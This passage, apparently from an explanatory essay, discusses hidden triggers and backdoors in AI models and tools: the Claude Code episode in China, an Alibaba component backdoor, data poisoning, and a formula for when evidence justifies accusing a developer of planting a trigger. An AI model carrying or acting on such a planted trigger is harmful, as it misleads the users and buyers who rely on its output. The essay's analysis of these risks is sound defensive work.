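Even when intent is clear, buyers can reach different decisions. Alibaba banned Claude Code, while the Chinese government's warning allowed users to upgrade to a version without the hidden code. In ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?*, Jeff Ding notes that other large Chinese companies did not all follow Alibaba. He also translates an anonymous comment about an older incident, in which a set of website components from Alibaba secretly covered buttons in snow on December 25. Many users called this a backdoor, and some companies reportedly stopped using the components. The snow did little harm, but customers who discover one hidden condition may reasonably wonder whether there are others.

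### Decisions that depend on the cause

The right repair depends on where a behavior came from. If a learned bias makes a model guess badly about Latvian clinics, clear security requirements in the prompt may be enough. If political training weakened the code the model writes, the developer could change that training, or a buyer could try retraining of the kind Hirundo sells. If an outsider poisoned public data, other developers who used the same data need a warning. If the developer planted the trigger, the buyer should stop using that developer's models rather than just remove the trigger, because there may be others that nobody has found.

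Anthropic could remove the check from Claude Code within days because programmers knew which lines to delete. Nobody can remove a behavior from a model's weights as precisely, and a fix for the wrong cause may hide the gap in tests without removing it elsewhere.

Sanctions and public accusations need much stronger evidence than a purchasing decision. Let B be the benefit of a correct accusation, C the cost of a false one, and p the probability that the accused is guilty. Accusing does more good than harm on average only if:

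p > C / (B + C)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accusation is justified only when p, the probability of a planted trigger, exceeds 90 percent. In the earlier examples, a modest gap left that probability at 1.2 or 12 percent, far below the threshold. Someone who thinks sabotage would be catastrophic and false accusations do fairly little harm would set a lower threshold, but it would have to be very low for a modest gap to justify an accusation.

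A false accusation can ruin an honest developer and leave the real attacker free, as could have happened if someone had blamed DeepSeek for Pliny's trigger. It can also encourage retaliation. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the week China warned against Claude Code, two US House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models. Each government is already suspicious of the other's models, so an accusation based on an ordinary bias could lead to restrictions that are hard to reverse.

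The strongest argument for accusing someone on weaker evidence is deterrence. If punishment requires conclusive proof, saboteurs who disguise a planted trigger well will escape it. But punishing every suspicious gap would also deter sabotage poorly, because developers would face sanctions whether or not they had planted anything.

Researchers can warn the public without accusing anyone by publishing the flaw rates for every customer they tested, sending the results to the developer, and saying that the cause is unknown. Governments can buy models only from developers that let an independent auditor inspect their training records. A developer's refusal would justify choosing another supplier, but it would be weak evidence of sabotage, since developers also keep training data private to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits.
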